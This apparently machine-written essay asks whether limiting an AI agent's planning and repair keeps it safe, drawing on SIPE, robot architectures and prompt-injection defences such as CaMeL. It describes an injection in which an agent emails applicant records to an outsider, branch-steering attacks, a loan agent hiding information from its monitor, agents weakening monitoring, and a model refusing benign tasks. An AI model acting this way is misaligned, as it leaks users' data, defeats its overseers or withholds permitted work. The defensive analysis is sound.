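A more basic problem with using MONA to limit lookahead is that it changes what training rewards without changing the agent's abilities. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an agent might know how to cheat but have no reason to. They add that a model could still pursue a long scheme if something other than this training gave it a motive. MONA can even teach far-sighted behavior if the overseer approves of each step. A company therefore could not infer from the short horizon used in training that an executor looks only a few steps ahead.

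### Limits that a company can check

A limit on action is much easier to verify. The company's servers could accept three commands from the database agent, then refuse any more until an evaluator has checked the result. This works however far ahead the agent has thought, and anyone with a reliable log can confirm that it worked.

Nobody can count a network's steps of thought the way they can count its actions. The Sokoban network outputs one move per turn, but its plan reaches the end of the game. Giving a network less computation doesn't reliably prevent planning either, since Bush and colleagues found signs of it even in a version that didn't process each board repeatedly. Stopping an agent for checks may even help it plan further ahead. The Sokoban network planned better after standing still, and a database agent that waits for approval after every third command may likewise have more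 time to think.

Reading activations can reveal some plans. The probes for Sokoban worked because researchers could guess that a plan would consist of directions on squares. It is much harder to guess how a language model represents a plan involving permissions and passwords. If a search for such a plan finds nothing, the agent may have no plan, or the method may have missed it. An agent's written reasoning is easier to read, but the loan agent learned to hide information from a monitor that read everything it wrote.

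The company can therefore limit how long the agent acts between checks, but not how far ahead it looks. Even short stretches of action are risky, because a single command can delete the old database, and an agent with its own aim can use three harmless-looking commands to prepare a fourth. The evaluator has to check what the three commands have made possible, such as an administrator session that is still open. The servers should also require approval before any irreversible command, even if it is the first of the three.

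## What built and deployed systems show

Engineers were restricting what executors may repair long before anyone proposed doing so for safety. They first did it for speed and simplicity, and more recently also to protect against people who plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Their systems give some idea of how useful a narrow executor can be and what damage a permitted repair can do.

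### Six problems and eight repairs

*Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985) describes how SIPE, a planning program from SRI International, repairs plans. It lists six problems that an unexpected event can cause in a plan and eight actions for changing the plan. A user types in what has happened, and SIPE works out what else must have changed. It then checks the rest of the plan for the six problems and tries a predefined repair for each one it finds.

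| Problem | What SIPE tries | When the planner has to search |
|---|---|---|
| The last action did not achieve its purpose | Add the purpose as a new goal | Always |
| A condition that was supposed to stay true has become false | Use a different object; otherwise make the condition a goal again | If no other object will do |
| The next action involves something unknown, such as an object's location | Add a check that the value is known | Never |
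| A condition that the plan relies on later will be false | Make it a goal | Always |
| The reason for choosing a method no longer holds | Use a different object; otherwise remove everything that followed from the choice and restore the original goal | If no other object will do |
| Parallel parts of the plan end without all their results | Add the missing results as goals | Always |

Four of the eight actions leave unsolved goals in the plan, which the ordinary planner then solves. Wilkins counts this access to the planner as a main advantage of the design. SIPE gives some practical support to the third step of the argument, since most of its repairs depend on a planner. It supports the fourth step less, because the repair module is not itself a planner and passes most failures on, as PLANEX did. PLANEX could only restart the old plan from a different point, which Wilkins thought would rarely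 help. For example, a block that a robot drops seldom lands where the plan says to pick it up.

In one test, the planner SIPE had to put block A on block C and any blue block on any red block. During the first move, a user reported that another block had appeared on top of the chosen red block. SIPE switched to the second red block and kept the rest of the plan. In a repeat of the test, the problem statement ruled out the second red block, so the switch failed. SIPE then added a step to move the unwanted block to the table.

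Switching objects is the most modest of these repairs, but it would be enough to cause trouble in the database move. Suppose the plan treats the account that runs the copying tool as an object SIPE may choose. After the copy fails, SIPE searches for another account that can read payroll and finds the administrator account. It accepts a switch only if it causes no new problem later in the plan, and this one causes none. SIPE has then used the account the evaluators refused, without calling its planner or comparing sequences of actions.

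The company could prevent this by adding the constraint "not the administrator account", just as the second test ruled out a red block. SIPE keeps such constraints when it switches objects, but when it removes a branch of the plan, it also drops the constraints that came from decisions in that branch. A refusal would therefore be lost if it was recorded as part of the choice of copying method and that method was removed, but not if it was recorded in the original problem.

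The number of repair actions listed for SIPE is a poor guide to what the program can do. A year earlier, *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins 1984) described only six, but they dealt with the same six kinds of problem. One action did two jobs that Wilkins later separated, and the program handled parallel goals by combining other steps.

Neither paper gives success rates. Wilkins reports that the repairs were useful in two test domains, but expects the general version to do poorly until someone adapts it to a particular domain. SIPE also receives correct information about what went wrong, so it doesn't have to detect failures itself. Detecting failures accounts for much of the difficulty that language-model agents have with faulty tools.

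### Robots that recover without search

In the mid-1980s, robots usually had one program that built a model of the world, another that made a plan and a third that carried it out. Planning was so slow that the world could change before the plan was ready. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes how at least three groups independently arrived at a similar solution a few years later, putting a middle layer between the planner and the machinery.

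The lowest layer, the controller, runs simple behaviors such as following a wall. The middle layer, the sequencer, chooses which behavior to run and responds when one fails. The top layer, the deliberator, does slow work such as planning. The sequencer may remember what has happened, but it usually must not search or predict the future, because that would take too long. Gat recommends behaviors that reliably detect their own failures, since nobody can build behaviors that never fail on a real robot.

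A robot called Alfred used this arrangement in two events at a 1993 contest. Its main behaviors were avoiding obstacles, finding a wall, lining up with it, following it and wandering. In the first event, Alfred had to leave a room full of furniture through a door that might be in any of three places. It had the room's size and its own heading, but not its position. It wandered for a minute, used the farthest points it had reached to estimate where it was, and then tried the three door locations in turn, moving on to the next if it wasn't out of the room within a time limit. Alfred came second, and Gat notes that the task required no planning.

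The second event took place in a maze. Alfred had an accurate map but was not given its starting position. The sequencer followed a wall and recorded each turn until the deliberator could match the turns to a unique place on the map. The deliberator also planned routes by exhaustive search, which was practical because the maze was small. Alfred was the only robot to complete this event, although someone had to tell it when it was near the coffeepot it was looking for.

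In the first event, an executor without search repaired its own failures well enough to be useful. The contest rules had more or less listed those failures in advance, since the door could be in only three places, so the result is weak evidence about failures that nobody listed. The contest also didn't isolate the effect of the three layers, because the competing robots differed in other ways.

The layers were not as separate in practice as in the design. After a collision, Alfred had to back away at once because stopping was not enough to relieve the strain on its motors. This response belonged in the sequencer, but the programmer put it in the controller because it had to be fast. A frozen database would put the company under similar pressure to let the agent make repairs itself.

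Gat accepts that a fast enough planner could go in the lowest layer, so the case for keeping search out of the executor was about speed. Faster computers weaken that case, but not a company's reasons for wanting someone to review a repair.

### Agents that can't revise their plans

Many software agents now read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in this material, and the agent's language model follows them as if they came from its user. One defense is to settle the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, but this leaves the agent little freedom to repair the plan.

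*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs with different limits. In the strictest, the agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so it can't respond to a failure. In the plan-then-execute design, the agent sees the results but can't change its choice of actions. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then send that manager one email. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the email's content. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends making the plan before any outside data arrives and keeping it fixed during execution.

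CaMeL, also from 2025, allows more complicated plans. One language model reads the user's request and writes a short computer program. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second language model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. The program can contain branches for different results, but the data cannot add new ones. The software cannot plan, so it can make only the repairs that the first model wrote in advance.

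Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how this affects task completion. They tested systems in which a main agent gives subtasks to specialized agents, using 112 tasks about industrial equipment and 97 office tasks involving email, banking, messaging and travel. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the office tasks, possibly because it associated the test with attacks, so its office figures exclude refusals.

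| Model | Industrial, no restriction | Industrial, CaMeL | Office, no restriction | Office, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

On the industrial tasks, the restriction lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Most of the additional failures occurred because the agent had committed to a fixed program too early. A result showed that the task needed another step, which an unrestricted agent could have added but the program did not contain.

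These figures probably overstate how many tasks are lost to restricted repair alone. CaMeL also prevents the planning model from seeing any data, so the model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output to make this workable. They also didn't test the intermediate option of letting the agent retry, wait or ask a person, which might recover some of the lost tasks.

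GPT-5.5 completed 82 percent of the industrial tasks and 73 percent of the office tasks with executors that could not plan. This is some of the clearest evidence against the claim that a useful executor must be a full planner. However, each specialized agent wrote its own program when its turn came, so the results don't show that planning during a task is unnecessary. No agent could revise a program that was already running.

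The planner had taken over some of the repair work. In one published run, the main agent had to find out which sensors could detect an overheating compressor, and its program already included a simpler backup question in case the first returned an error. A more capable model can presumably anticipate more of these failures, which may explain why the stronger models generally lost less. However, Claude Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1 on the industrial tasks.

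Averaged over the five models, the restriction cut the share of test attacks that succeeded from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the restriction lowered its score on the office tasks by 13 points with no security benefit that the test could measure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

Some of the failures involved no attacker. When a specialized agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The main program had no step to check for this, so it carried on. In the database move, loading the outdated backup would be the same kind of mistake.

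### Returning a failure to the planner

Returning difficult failures to the planner, as PLANEX and SIPE did, is riskier when strangers can influence what the planner reads about them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first asked the second for information about job applicants, summarized it, and told the third to send the summary to a colleague. Someone had hidden an instruction in the applicant records. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the third agent's planning model had not yet written its program, and the summary became part of its instructions. The program it wrote included an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

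They also prove that the problem is general. If a system has more than one agent, reads any untrusted data and lets agents pass results to one another freely, some request will let that data influence a plan. In one case in the proof, an agent calls another, receives a result, and calls it again with instructions based on that result. A request for a planner to repair a failure takes the same form if it quotes an error message. In the database case, an attacker who could write the error message might be able to suggest a repair.

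The proposed remedy is to keep instructions and data in separate channels. An agent may pass on results as sealed values, but the instructions it gives to another agent must not depend on them. With this change, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded. Claude Fable 5's success rate changed little or not at all, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 42 to 27 percent on the office tasks. The remedy would also make repair harder. The database planner would learn that the copy had failed, but it could not read the message about payroll, which it needs to choose a sensible repair.

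Even retrying a failed task is risky in this setting. The original version of CaMeL could retry, and other researchers found that the pattern of failures can reveal protected information. The version with separate channels does not retry.

A company could instead have the planner write all the repairs in advance and let the executor choose among them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. An attacker can't add a branch to the plan, but can use a fake button, for example, to steer the agent into a branch that is dangerous in the circumstances. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also finds that a trustworthy plan alone doesn't prevent this, and tests a rule under which permissions expire when the agent moves to a different branch.

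Suppose the database plan contains the branch "if the payroll table is unreadable, log in as administrator". An executor that can only follow branches will use the administrator account whenever it receives that error, even if the error is false. A fixed plan protects the company only to the extent that its evaluators have checked every branch, including those they expect never to be used.

### Repair rules that move into the model

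Most current agents combine a language model with an ordinary program that runs its commands. The program usually determines which tools the model may use, how often to retry and when to stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between model and program after Descartes, who divided the mind from the body, and compares three places to put control.

Bounded services, such as those in Drexler's earlier proposal for AI services, plan, check and advise, but people keep the authority to act. At the other extreme, integrated agents learn for themselves how to use memory, recover from errors and decide when to stop. Most present agents fall in between. The paper predicts that integrated agents will cope better with changing surroundings than bounded services but will be harder to restrict and audit. Bounded services can still do harm through bad or persuasive advice, especially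 if people stop checking it. These claims rest on arguments about designs rather than measurements, and the paper leaves open which approach will work best.

The most useful point about repair in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* is that the boundary between the model and the surrounding program can move without any visible change to the product. When developers train an agent on the results of its actions, the agent may learn its own habits for choosing tools, recovering from errors and stopping. These habits are harder to read and change than a rule in the surrounding program, such as "retry three times, then stop". The paper predicts that this drift will continue unless developers resist it.

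Small changes to the surrounding program can also make a model much more capable than it looked in earlier tests, as the warning about faulty tools did for several models. A company that relied on the executor's weakness would have to retest it after each such change. Limits that the company's own servers enforce stay in place when the model changes, but according to the paper, they can't replace good aims, because a trained agent may learn to get around them.

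### When one fix is enough

In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had read routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. This kind of harm doesn't require a long plan. If an agent can change a setting that the monitoring depends on, it may only have to misread one instruction and run one command. An executor could do this even if it looked only one step ahead or had failed every test of planning.

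The attack on the three agents also needed only one extra command, the email to the outsider. The approved part of the plan had already given the third agent the applicants' records, so it didn't have to find them or work out how to get them. A repair can do serious damage in one step for the same reason. By the time the database copy fails, the approved plan has frozen the old database and given the agent access to both servers.

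Single fixes are probably overrepresented in such cases, so the cases don't show that most harm comes from them. Companies can disclose only what they detect, and they mostly choose what to disclose. One forbidden command is fairly easy to find in a log, but a long plan made of permitted commands could escape notice. The reports also can't show how many incidents a narrower repair vocabulary would have prevented, because nobody ran the same agents on the same work with the narrower vocabulary.

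These systems show that a single local fix can cause harm, which undermines the common inference that an executor is safe if it is not a full planner. If researchers proved that an executor was not a full planner, the company using it would know that the executor could not achieve some goals, but not whether one of its permitted repairs could disable a monitor, expose a payroll table or delete a backup.

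A short list of allowed repairs limits how many situations an executor can bring about, but the company also has to consider what each repair could do at each point in the plan. A list containing only "change the account that runs the copying tool" lets the agent use the administrator account. A list containing "retry", "wait", "ask the payroll owner" and "unfreeze the old database" is longer but much safer. Unfreezing the database is harmless before the copy begins, but between steps five and six it would let staff save changes that never reach the new server.
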